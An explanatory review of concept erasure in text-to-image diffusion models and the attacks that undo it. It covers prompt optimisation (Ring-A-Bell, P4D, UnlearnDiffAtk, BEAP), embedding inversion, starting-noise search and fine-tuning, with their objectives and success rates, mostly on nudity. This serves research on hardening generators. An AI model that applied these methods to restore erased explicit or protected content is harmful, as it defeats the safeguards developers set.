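# Robustness of concept unlearning across attack types: partial mitigation and full robustness

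## What concept unlearning does to an image generator, and how it can be attacked

Concept unlearning, often called concept erasure, means changing a text-to-image model after training so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a living painter's style, or golf balls. The change is supposed to leave everything else the model can draw as it was. Much of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a model whose weights (the numbers set by training) anyone can download. Attackers have made it produce erased concepts by exploiting almost every part of it, from the prompt to the random noise that generation starts from.

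### How a latent diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, developers add random noise to real images and adjust a neural network until it predicts the noise they added. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted noise at each of many steps.

Doing this on full-size images is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cut the cost by moving the work off the pixels. Their encoder $\mathcal{E}$ compresses an image $x$ into a much smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent, and a decoder turns a finished latent back into an image. The noise goes onto the latent and comes off the latent. The network, a U-Net, minimises

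$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the latent at noise level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the noise that went in, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, $\theta$ stands for the weights and $c$ for the text. Generation begins with a random $z_T$ and works down to $z_0$, often in about 50 steps. With a deterministic sampler such as DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models), no randomness enters after the start. The text and the starting noise together then fix the picture.

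The text comes in through a text encoder, which turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one per token. This is the text embedding $c$. Inside the U-Net, cross-attention layers connect those vectors to places in the image:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Each location in the latent has a query $Q$. Each prompt token, with embedding $c$, has a key $K = W_K c$ and a value $V = W_V c$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices of learned weights. The better a location's query matches a token's key, the more that token's value contributes to that part of the image. The prompt affects the image only through these two matrices, so many erasure methods modify them.

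One more piece is classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without its condition, by blanking the condition at random during training. At generation time the network makes two predictions per step, one for the prompt and one for an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t)\right], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

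The term in brackets is what the prompt contributes. A larger $\alpha$ gives images that follow the prompt more closely and vary less. Because of this training, the model can also generate images with no text at all, which some attacks exploit.

### Why developers erase after training

The alternative to unlearning is to remove the unwanted images from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, in a training run of 150,000 GPU-hours. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) compared the new model with version 1.4 on the 4,703 prompts of I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a benchmark drawn from real users' prompts. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from the filtered version 2.0. Users also complained that image quality had dropped. *Ablating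 Concepts in Text to Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds that developers cannot afford to train a new model for every removal request.

Filtering the output takes far less compute. The first Stable Diffusion release came with such a filter, but anyone who has the code can switch it off. They can also switch off methods that steer generation away from a concept while the model runs, such as Safe Latent Diffusion. This is less of a problem for a hosted service, where users cannot reach the filter, though a well-chosen prompt may still get past it.

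Erasure changes the model's weights and takes little compute. In *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026) compare 150,000 hours for retraining with two and a half hours on one GPU for the method of Gandikota and colleagues.

### ESD: training the model away from a concept

That method is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. Its starting point is a wish about probabilities. Write $\theta^*$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the new ones. The new model should produce an image $x$ with probability

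$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

so that an image becomes rarer the more confidently the original model would associate it with the concept $c$. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule lets one replace $P(c \mid x)$ with a ratio of things the model can estimate, and taking the gradient of the logarithm turns the fraction into a subtraction. In a diffusion model the noise prediction stands in for that gradient, up to scale and sign, so the wish becomes a target for the noise prediction:

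$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t) \;\leftarrow\; \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, t)\right]$$

ESD subtracts the bracketed term that classifier-free guidance adds, so the model learns to push the image away from the prompt instead of towards it. At $\eta = 1$, the target is the original prediction reflected through the prediction for an empty prompt.

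Each training step needs two copies of the model, one frozen and one being trained. The trained copy receives the concept's name and produces a partly denoised latent. The frozen copy predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once with an empty prompt, and the developer combines the two predictions into the target above. The loss, which *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out in full, is the squared distance between that target and the trained copy's prediction. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 such steps. They needed no images because the frozen model supplies all the information about the concept.

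ESD has two variants, which train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers. It suits erasing an artist's style, because the effect depends on the artist's name appearing in the prompt and other styles stay mostly intact. ESD-u trains only the rest of the U-Net. Its effect is broader and depends less on wording, so it suits erasing nudity, which many prompts produce without mentioning it. Neither variant changes the text encoder or the autoencoder.

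The first results on ordinary prompts were good. ESD-u cut the number of flagged images by 83%, from 796 to 134. Raising the strength to $\eta = 10$ increased the cut to 92%, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of unrelated objects fell by 34%, compared with 7% at $\eta = 1$. Erasure had little effect on some concepts. After the erasure of "church", the model mostly stopped drawing crosses, but the classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the images, down from 74%.

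### UCE: solving for the new weights

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023), requires no training. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are matrices that multiply the text embedding, so a developer can choose the output for a given embedding and solve for the matrix that produces it.

The developer draws up a set $E$ of concepts to erase and a set $P$ to preserve. For each erased concept $c_i$ the developer picks a replacement $c_i^*$: the word "art" for an artist's name, an empty prompt for nudity. The desired output is whatever the old matrix gave for the replacement, $v_i^* = W^{\text{old}} c_i^*$. The new matrix $W$ should minimise

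$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - v_i^*\|_2^2 \;+\; \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2$$

The first sum sends each erased concept to its replacement and the second holds the preserved concepts where they were. This is ordinary least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one line:

$$W = \left(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\right)\left(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\right)^{-1}$$

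The second bracket has to be invertible, which a short list of concepts does not guarantee. The version in *Empty SPACE* (2026) has a third term in the objective that ensures that it is. The developer applies the formula only to the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, leaving the query matrices, the remaining U-Net layers, the text encoder and the autoencoder unchanged. The edit takes less than a minute.

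UCE erased everyday objects more effectively than ESD-u. Averaged over ten classes, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6% with UCE and to 12.6% with ESD-u, and UCE did less harm to accuracy on the other nine classes. UCE could also erase 100 artists at once before image quality deteriorated, but quality collapsed at 500. UCE was weaker on nudity, which it reduced by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper had reported an 83% reduction for ESD-u on the same benchmark with the same detector, so even the most favorable results in this field are hard to compare across papers.

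A little algebra on the UCE solution shows where it leaves room. Call the second bracket, before inversion, $M$. For any new embedding $c'$, the edit changes the output by

$$(W - W^{\text{old}})\,c' = \sum_{E} \left(v_i^* - W^{\text{old}} c_i\right)\left(c_i^T M^{-1} c'\right)$$

If the last factor is zero for every erased concept, the edited matrix maps $c'$ exactly as the original matrix did. With one erased vector, the edit acts along a single direction of the embedding space and leaves all directions orthogonal to it (in the geometry that $M^{-1}$ defines) unchanged. The edit does nothing to prevent an embedding in those directions from bringing the concept back, but whether one can needs to be tested.

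ESD has no such formula, but its loss has a similar limit. It constrains only the model's predictions for the concept's name, on latents that arise from that name, so the effect on other inputs depends on how far the training generalises. A model can therefore stop generating a concept from its name in two ways. It may steer away from a concept it can still generate, which researchers call avoidance, or the concept itself may have become unlikely under the model, which they call removal. Good results on ordinary prompts don't show which has happened.

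Recent papers still use both methods as reference points. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) includes ESD-x and UCE among its baselines. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) uses ESD as a baseline, along with a method that adapts the ESD loss to flow-matching models, which are newer generators that predict a velocity instead of noise. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) chooses UCE partly because it works with any architecture that has linear cross-attention projections.

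### Who attacks, and with what

In 2023 Gandikota and colleagues claimed that ESD would work even against a user who had the weights, so developers could safely distribute an erased model. Other researchers started testing claims like this within months. Their attacks differ in what the attacker can see and change.

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) used images of the erased concept to learn a new word embedding for it, without changing the erased model, a method they call Concept Inversion. In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting noise that makes the erased model generate the concept from an empty prompt. The table lists these attacks alongside the other main types.

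| Threat type | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | A named attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, black-box | Nothing of the erased model; at most a public stand-in | The words of the prompt | Ring-A-Bell |
| Prompt, white-box | The erased model's weights and gradients | The words of the prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk |
| Embedding | Weights and gradients, plus images of the concept | The vector for a word, which need not match any real word | Concept Inversion |
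| Image input | A stand-in model | An input image, together with the prompt | MMA-Diffusion |
| Starting noise | Weights and gradients, plus an image of the concept | The noise from which generation begins | TINA |
| Weights | The weights | The weights themselves, through further training or lower numerical precision | Relearning by fine-tuning |

Four of the six rows count as white-box, but the attacks differ greatly. One attacker uses the gradients to choose better words for the prompt, another feeds the model a vector that no typed prompt could produce, and the last changes the model's weights. When a paper reports that a defence withstands white-box attack, readers need to check which of these the researchers tried. Mansi and colleagues are careful to distinguish them. Their main "adaptive" attacker knows the weights and the erasure procedure but works only through prompts, and they test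 changes to the weights separately.

Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, consider access to the weights rare in practice and value attacks that require it mainly as stress tests. That is fair for a hosted service, where the user types a prompt, perhaps uploads an image, and receives a picture. It is hard to reconcile with Stable Diffusion, where everyone who downloads the model has full access to the weights. Mansi and colleagues add that closed weights can also be exposed through breaches, insiders or reverse engineering.

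The black-box prompt and image-input rows apply directly to a hosted model. The white-box prompt row can apply indirectly, because the attack produces a text prompt that someone can find using a downloaded copy and then type into a service that runs a similar model, though it may not work there. Attacks on embeddings, starting noise and weights mostly require the attacker to run a copy of the model, unless the service accepts such inputs. Every row applies to downloadable weights, and the developer cannot recall or patch copies that people have already downloaded.

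An attack with less access to the erased model can succeed more often than one with more access. In tests on nudity by Mansi and colleagues, MMA-Diffusion, which is constructed without access to the erased model, succeeded against ESD 87.3% of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's gradients, succeeded 76.1% of the time. Against UCE, the rates were 86.7% and 43.0%. A developer who tests only the attack with the most access can therefore miss the most successful one.

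### From attack success rate to full robustness

Those percentages are attack success rates (ASR). The tester runs a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attack attempts, collects the images, and passes each image $I_a$ to a detector $D$ that returns 1 if it finds the erased concept and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} D(I_a)$$

A lower attack success rate (ASR) means a better defence. (Kim and Qi use essentially the same formula but call it Erasure Success Rate, which is confusing because a lower rate still means better erasure.) The detector depends on the concept. Xiang and colleagues used NudeNet for nudity and separate image classifiers for artistic styles and objects. Any mistakes the detector makes affect the ASR.

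Xiang and colleagues ran six attacks against eight models from which developers had erased nudity. Three of these models, ESD, UCE, and SalUn, are enough to show the pattern. SalUn edits only the weights most closely tied to the concept. P4D is another white-box prompt attack, and MMA-Diffusion is included here as a prompt attack. The last two rows are calculated from the six above them.

| Attack | ESD | UCE | SalUn |
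|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion (prompt, black-box) | 13.1% | 32.6% | 1.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell (prompt, black-box) | 50.5% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| P4D (prompt, white-box) | 69.0% | 76.1% | 15.5% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk (prompt, white-box) | 76.1% | 78.9% | 13.4% |
| Concept Inversion (embedding) | 74.7% | 49.3% | 2.8% |
| TINA (starting noise) | 82.4% | 82.4% | 71.1% |
| Average | 61.0% | 58.1% | 17.4% |
| Highest | 82.4% | 82.4% | 71.1% |

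An attacker who has the weights can use whichever attack works best, and against SalUn that attack succeeds about seven times in ten. SalUn looks much stronger when judged by its average ASR, which would satisfy a developer's promise to keep the average below 20%, because the average includes weaker attacks that this attacker would not use. The average also depends on which attacks are tested. Adding three more weak prompt attacks would lower SalUn's average without making the model any safer, while the highest ASR can only stay the same or rise as testers add attacks.

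This suggests a working definition. Let $K$ be the set of threat types under test, and for each type $k$ let $\mathrm{ASR}_k(\theta, b_k)$ be the highest success rate that any tested attack of that type reaches within a budget $b_k$. An erased model is fully robust, relative to those choices, if

$$\max_{k \in K}\; \mathrm{ASR}_k(\theta, b_k) < \tau \qquad \text{and} \qquad U(\theta^*) - U(\theta) \le \delta$$

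The left-hand side of the first condition is the worst-case ASR, and $\tau$ is the level the developer states in advance. $U$ measures utility, or how well the model still produces everything it was not meant to forget, and $\delta$ is the loss of utility the developer will accept. Mitigation is partial if the erasure lowers the ASR under at least one threat type, compared with the original model, but the model fails at least one of the two conditions.

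The budget is necessary because someone with unlimited training time and images can teach a model even a concept it never contained, so no model would pass without a limit. A developer can only hope to show that recovery takes more than a stated number of queries, search steps or training images. The utility condition is needed because a model that returns only grey static has an ASR of zero. Loss of utility is a concern for SalUn, which lowered the model's CLIP score, a measure of how well images match their prompts, from 31.3 to 26.2 in tests by Mansi and colleagues.

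All the entries in the maximum should also come from the same test, because a worst case combined from several papers would mean very little. Xiang and colleagues report a 13.1% success rate for MMA-Diffusion against ESD, while Mansi and colleagues report 87.3%. They used different versions of Stable Diffusion, 1.4 and 1.5, and probably also chose different prompts and defined nudity differently.

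Most of the argument, though, is about what belongs in $K$. SalUn's worst case of 71.1% comes from TINA. If $K$ excludes starting noise, the worst case falls to 15.5%, which many developers might accept. One objection to counting TINA is that it starts with a picture of the concept and works back to the noise that reproduces it, so the attacker already has what the attack recovers. If that objection holds, SalUn comes close to full robustness on this table, at least on the first condition; otherwise, all three models are far from it.

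## Attacks through prompts, and training against them

Researchers first tested erased models with prompts, because every user of an image generator can type one. A tester can run prompts that people have already written, build new ones using a public model as a stand-in for the erased one, or optimise them on the erased model itself. The early erasure methods failed all three kinds of test, for somewhat different reasons.

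### Prompts that people have already written

The usual fixed list is I2P, a benchmark of real users' prompts. Besides nudity, it covers violence, self-harm and shocking content, according to *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Testers use the prompts as written, without any search or optimisation. Most nudity tests run the roughly 140 prompts that produced the most explicit images in the original model, and count how many of the resulting images a detector flags.

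After ESD had erased nudity, the model still produced it for 20.42% of these prompts. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute this to ESD's choice of a single word to erase. They compared the noise the model predicts at the start of generation for "nudity" and for four related words, before and after erasure. In the original model, the prediction for "naked" is close to the one for "nudity", and ESD changed both substantially. The predictions for "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" are further away, and ESD barely changed them. Five words at one noise level is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a loss that involves only the concept's name. Erasure that reaches little beyond a near synonym would miss many of the other words people use in prompts.

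### Prompts built on a stand-in

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion use a text encoder to produce prompts, without querying the erased model. Ring-A-Bell extracts a general representation of the concept from the encoder, then searches for words whose embedding is close to it. MMA-Diffusion searches for words whose embedding matches that of a particular prompt naming the concept. The attacker then gives these prompts to the erased model and hopes they transfer.

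Researchers label these attacks differently depending on whether they count the text encoder as part of the model under attack. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Exploitable*, describe both attacks as black-box with access to the text encoder. Chin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay*, list MMA-Diffusion as white-box. The distinction hardly matters for Stable Diffusion, because its encoder is public.

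ESD and UCE are vulnerable to this attack because they do not change the text encoder. A prompt that the attacker matched on the public copy reaches the erased U-Net with the same embedding, so only the changes to the U-Net can block it, and they often failed to. In tests by Gong and colleagues, Ring-A-Bell's prompts produced nudity 83.10% of the time on the original model, 69.72% on ESD and 33.10% on UCE.

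Transfer can also fail. Komaei Koma and colleagues tried the 200 most explicit I2P prompts on MACE, another method that edits the cross-attention matrices, and found nudity in 12% of the images. The rate fell to 2% when they used Ring-A-Bell's prompts instead of the originals.

### Prompts optimised on the erased model

With the weights in hand, an attacker can use the erased model's own gradients to choose the words. P4D (short for Prompting4Debugging) runs the original model next to the erased one. It looks for a prompt $c'$ that makes the erased model predict the noise the original would have predicted for the forbidden prompt $c$:

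$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t) - \epsilon_{\text{orig}}\big\|_2^2, \qquad \text{where } \epsilon_{\text{orig}} = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c, t)$$

Here, as before, $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the erased ones.

UnlearnDiffAtk, which Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, introduced, does without the original model. It relies on the fact that a diffusion model can double as a classifier. Take a picture $x$, add noise to it, and see which prompt lets the model predict that noise best. If all prompts are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

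$$p_\theta(c \mid x) \propto \exp\left\{-\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c, t)\|_2^2\,\right]\right\}$$

where $z_t$ is now the noised latent of $x$. The attacker picks a picture that shows the erased concept and looks for the prompt $c'$ that makes $p_\theta(c' \mid x)$ as large as possible. Written out in full, this probability has a sum over all rival prompts in its denominator, which is expensive to compute. Zhang and colleagues replace each term of the sum with an upper bound and drop whatever does not depend on $c'$. What remains is

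$$\min_{c'}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, c', t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

The attack uses the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, but it changes the prompt and keeps the weights fixed. Since prompts consist of discrete tokens, the attack optimises embeddings and maps them back to real tokens, which it places in front of an existing I2P prompt.

The results, now three years old, changed how the field judged erasure. P4D succeeded on 69.71% of the nudity prompts against ESD, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 76.05%. Those rates include prompts that worked without an attack, so UnlearnDiffAtk added about 56 points. It also raised the rate from 2% to 32% on Van Gogh's style, from 14% to 60% on churches, and from 2% to 24% on garbage trucks. UnlearnDiffAtk took about 26 minutes per prompt on a single GPU, and P4D took 35. When Zhang and colleagues took the target pictures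 from Stable Diffusion 2.1 instead of the version they were attacking, the nudity rate fell only to 73.94%, so the attacker needs a suitable picture but not the original model.

A gradient search finds inputs that ESD's loss leaves unconstrained. For UCE, the algebra left open whether any embedding could exploit the gaps in the edit. Gong and colleagues found one by solving for an embedding that the edited matrices map to nearly the same output that the original matrices gave for "nudity". The UCE model generated nude images again when they gave it this embedding.

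### The gibberish objection

Many optimised prompts read as nonsense. A service could block them with a simple language filter in front of the model, in which case we would learn little about real users from a high ASR. Komaei Koma and colleagues found that a gibberish detector flagged every Ring-A-Bell prompt. The prompts' average perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, was 4,736, compared with 505 for I2P.

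The objection is weaker than those figures suggest. The same detector also flagged 51% of I2P's own prompts, which people wrote. Users of image generators often type strings of keywords, so a filter strict enough to stop Ring-A-Bell may also reject many ordinary prompts. UnlearnDiffAtk keeps most of the human prompt and is harder to detect. On a different perplexity measure, used by Chin and colleagues, its prompts scored about 3.5 times as high as I2P's, while Ring-A-Bell's scored 23 times as high. A language filter, like any other filter, also protects only a hosted model.

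Komaei Koma and colleagues propose BEAP, an attack meant to remove the objection altogether. The attacker knows which concept the developer erased and can submit text and see the resulting images, but has no access to weights, gradients or the model's text encoder. A language model searches over readable sentences by rephrasing the request, and separate scoring models rate each image for the presence of the concept, its match to the original request and its quality. The budget is 100 images per starting prompt. The gibberish detector flagged 26% of the resulting prompts, about half the rate for I2P.

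BEAP restored nudity generation for an average of 97.8% of prompts across five erasure methods (UCE, ESD, MACE, SPM and Receler), compared with 56.2% for UnlearnDiffAtk. The search did not use the detector that produced these figures. Attempts used about 32 images on average, counting each failure as the maximum of 100.

A black-box attack with readable prompts therefore did better than a white-box one, but BEAP's 97.8% counts a success if any one of up to 100 images works. With one try per prompt, the original, unerased model gave a flagged image for only 50% of the same prompts. Under a stricter criterion, which also requires the image to match the request and look good, BEAP's rates ran from 28% against UCE to 72% against SPM. UnlearnDiffAtk's ran from 10% to 32%, and Ring-A-Bell scored zero against all five. The golf-ball test is easier to interpret. Receler produced no golf balls from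 50 ordinary prompts that asked for one, and BEAP got them back for 92% of those prompts. A hosted service that relied on Receler and a gibberish filter would have little protection against a user who kept trying, unless it also limited repeated queries.

Some defences resisted readable prompts better than others. The attack by Chin and colleagues was tried only on prompts that had not produced nudity on their own. With the attack, 48.71% of these prompts produced nudity against ESD, 36.27% against Receler, 29.62% against RECE and 17.60% against AdvUnlearn. Of the four defences, only ESD was developed without an attack built into its training.

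### Adversarial training for erasure

The idea comes from work on image classifiers. The developer attacks the model during training, finds an input that brings the concept back, trains the model to treat that input as it treats the concept's name, and then attacks again. Each round has two steps:

$$c_{\text{adv}} \leftarrow \arg\min_{c}\; L_{\text{attack}}(c;\, \theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{erase}}(\theta;\, c_{\text{adv}})$$

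The attack loss is often UnlearnDiffAtk's, and the erasure loss is often ESD's, with $c_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the concept's name. The inner attack usually searches over embeddings without converting them back to real words. This is faster, and since every prompt becomes an embedding, a model that resisted all embeddings would resist all prompts.

At 26 minutes per attack, running one full attack at each of a thousand training steps would take 18 days. To save time, every method in this family replaces the full attack with something faster, and the methods differ mainly in what they give up. The first four date from 2023 and 2024 and now serve mostly as baselines.

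*R.A.C.E* (Kim, Min and Yang, 2024) trains a model against an attack that uses a single noise level, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk averages its loss over many. Kim and colleagues found that an attack at one level could bring nudity back in an ESD model, and that it worked better at the noisier levels. The attack looks for a small change $\delta$ to the concept's embedding $c$ that moves no coordinate by more than a fixed amount. The erasure step is ESD's, except that the copy being trained receives $c + \delta$ while the target is unchanged. Over many steps, the model learns to give the same harmless output for all embeddings near the concept's.

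This lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success on nudity from 80% to 47%, on Van Gogh's style from 36% to 4% and on churches from 68% to 38%. It did little for violence (79% to 68%) or illegal activity (85% to 80%). Image quality also worsened. For the nudity model, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), rose from 18.88 to 25.16. After Kim and colleagues erased parachutes, a classifier's accuracy on other objects was 41%, compared with 57% under plain ESD. When they added a penalty on changes to the weights, quality recovered a little, but UnlearnDiffAtk's success went back up to 62%.

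RECE drops gradient search. It starts from a UCE edit and computes the embedding $c'$ that the edited matrices treat most nearly as the original matrices treated the concept:

$$c' = \arg\min_{v}\;\left[\lambda\,\|v\|_2^2 + \sum_i \|W_i^{\text{old}} c - W_i^{\text{new}} v\|_2^2\right]$$

The sum runs over the key and value matrices of all the cross-attention layers. The $\lambda$ term keeps $c'$ short, so that erasing it changes the matrices less and does less harm to other concepts. Finding $c'$ is again a least-squares problem, so a formula gives it directly. RECE then erases $c'$ with the UCE formula and repeats both steps. For nudity, Gong and colleagues stopped after three rounds, when the computed embeddings no longer produced nude images. The whole edit takes 3.4 seconds, compared with about an hour for ESD on the same GPU.

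On the full I2P list, a detector counted 646 exposed body parts in images from the original model, 186 with UCE and 66 with RECE. Ring-A-Bell's success rate fell from 33.10% with UCE to 13.38% with RECE. The gain was modest against attacks that use gradients, with UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate falling from 79.58% to 65.49%. UnlearnDiffAtk also succeeded 65.49% of the time against the concept-ablation method of Kumari and colleagues, which has no adversarial step but changes all of the U-Net's weights, while RECE changes 2.23% of them.

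Receler leaves the existing weights alone and adds small new modules, called erasers, to the cross-attention layers. Training resembles ESD's, with adversarial embeddings mixed in. Its strength is that it disturbs other images very little. AdvUnlearn, from 2024, differs from the others in where it puts the defence. It trains the text encoder and leaves the U-Net as it was. It also has an explicit utility term. Alongside the erasure loss on the adversarial input, its objective includes

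$$\lambda\; \mathbb{E}_{c_r}\left[\,\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c_r, t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c_r, t)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

where the $c_r$ are ordinary prompts from a retention set. The term penalises the model whenever its predictions for harmless prompts drift from the original's.

Moving the defence to the text encoder also helps against attacks that craft prompts using a substitute encoder. Ring-A-Bell matches embeddings on the public encoder, and the same words no longer give the same embedding once the developer has changed the encoder. This protection lasts only while the hardened encoder stays in place. A hosted service can ensure that, but a publisher of downloadable weights cannot stop users from replacing the encoder.

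Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, compared how well these methods and their own, S-GRACE, erase nudity. They reran some baselines and took other figures from earlier papers that used the same set-up. On ordinary prompts, the original model has a CLIP score of 31.34.

| Method | Part it changes | I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | CLIP score | Minutes to erase |
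|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD (no adversarial step) | U-Net | 14.00% | 26.06% | 75.00% | 80.00% | 30.12 | 40 |
| RECE | Key and value matrices | 15.49% | 13.38% | 64.79% | 65.49% | 30.95 | under 1 |
| RACE | U-Net | 5.00% | 19.72% | 49.00% | 47.00% | 29.42 | 72 |
| Receler | Added modules | 26.76% | 1.10% | 31.20% | 42.25% | 31.02 | 90 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 7.75% | 16.90% | 19.72% | 21.13% | 29.30 | 1,170 |
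| S-GRACE | Text encoder | 2.11% | 5.63% | 14.79% | 12.68% | 29.44 | 4 |

Adversarial training helps against the white-box attacks P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk in every row. Among the older methods, AdvUnlearn was the most robust but also by far the slowest, and it spends about 16 of its 19.5 hours on the inner attack. The number of attacks used in training cannot fully explain robustness, because Receler trains on 500 adversarial embeddings and does better against both attacks than RACE, which trains on 1,000.

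### Cheaper and more representative inner attacks

Yin and colleagues argue that attacks designed to save time fail to find the concept. The attack loss is an average over noise levels and random noise, and these attacks estimate it from very few samples. RACE draws one sample and keeps it for the whole search, while AdvUnlearn draws a new one at each step.

Yin and colleagues tested how the number of samples used to search for an embedding affects how closely its images resemble the erased concept. They stopped ESD partway through erasing nudity, churches and Van Gogh's style, then attacked the models with searches that used 100 samples, ten or one. The average resemblance scores were 26.22 with 100 samples, 24.97 with ten and 23.79 with one. A developer who trains against the one-sample embeddings is therefore partly training against something other than the concept.

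S-GRACE keeps the single sample and adds a term to the attack loss that rewards embeddings for similarity to the concept's name, as measured by the original text encoder. This raised the resemblance score to 24.73, close to that of the ten-sample search. Despite the seemingly small change in score, the term cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate against the finished defence from 73.94% to 12.68%. Weighting the term too heavily brought the rate back up to 37.32%, presumably because the search then stays too close to the name itself. S-GRACE takes only four minutes because it needs just 32 adversarial embeddings and its erasure step doesn't have to pass gradients through the large U-Net.

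The erasure step pushes the encoder's output for each adversarial embedding away from the concept. It also keeps that output near its original value and preserves the outputs for a list of related but harmless prompts. When Yin and colleagues removed either of these constraints, UnlearnDiffAtk's success fell to zero, but the model also became useless, with a CLIP score of about 16.

S-GRACE worked much less well on broader concepts. UnlearnDiffAtk still succeeded 37.62% of the time on violence and 73.47% on illegal activity. When Yin and colleagues generated images from the embeddings that the inner attack had found for these two concepts, the images did not look like violence or illegal activity in any round, so the training had no representative examples of either concept.

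AEGIS addresses the same problem by changing the target, the output that the model learns to give. Li and colleagues think the problem comes more from this target than from the adversarial input. ESD's target steers the model away from the word "nudity", which may be at the edge of the concept. AEGIS instead steers it away from an optimised embedding. The search adjusts this embedding until the original model's prediction for it is close to both the original model's prediction for the concept's name and the partly erased model's current prediction for the same name. The target therefore changes as the model changes.

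Replacing only the target in ESD lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate on nudity from 76.05% to 26.06%, and doing the same in AdvUnlearn lowered it from 64.79% to 5.63%. The AdvUnlearn baseline is much worse here than in the table above, probably because Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net. Against the full AEGIS method, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 8.45% of the time, P4D 12.06% and Ring-A-Bell 3.52%. SalUn came close, at 11.27% against UnlearnDiffAtk, but its FID was 33.62, compared with 17.43 for AEGIS and 16.7 for the original model.

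AEGIS also protects utility without a retention set. It penalises the distance between the new weights and the old ones, but only when the penalty's gradient conflicts with the erasure gradient. The evidence does not establish that the optimised target is the centre of the concept, as Li and colleagues describe it. The formula contains no synonyms, and the support for a "centre" comes from distances to the same five words as before. The drop in ASR is still well supported, at least for prompt attacks on nudity.

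### Where the protection stops

Training lowers the erasure loss on the embeddings that the inner attack visits. On other embeddings, the loss falls only as far as the network generalises. ESD trains on a single embedding, RACE on samples from a small box around that embedding, RECE on a few computed vectors, and AdvUnlearn on 800 embeddings. Erasure is not guaranteed even inside RACE's box, because a short gradient search can miss the point where the loss is highest.

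This kind of training began with image classifiers, where a small box is a sensible limit. The usual attacker there may change each pixel only slightly, so that a person would not notice, and the box contains every such change. Someone attacking an image generator can type any words, and the resulting embedding may lie far from the concept's name. RACE's remaining 47% under UnlearnDiffAtk is about what one would expect from a defence that covers little beyond the neighbourhood of that name.

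RECE removes female nudity more thoroughly than male nudity. On I2P, it cut detections of female nudity from 204 to 8, but of male nudity only from 56 to 10. This bias comes from the word "nudity", which RECE uses to compute its adversarial embeddings. When Gong and colleagues gave that word to the original model 20 times, generating three images each time, the detector counted 89 female body parts and one male.

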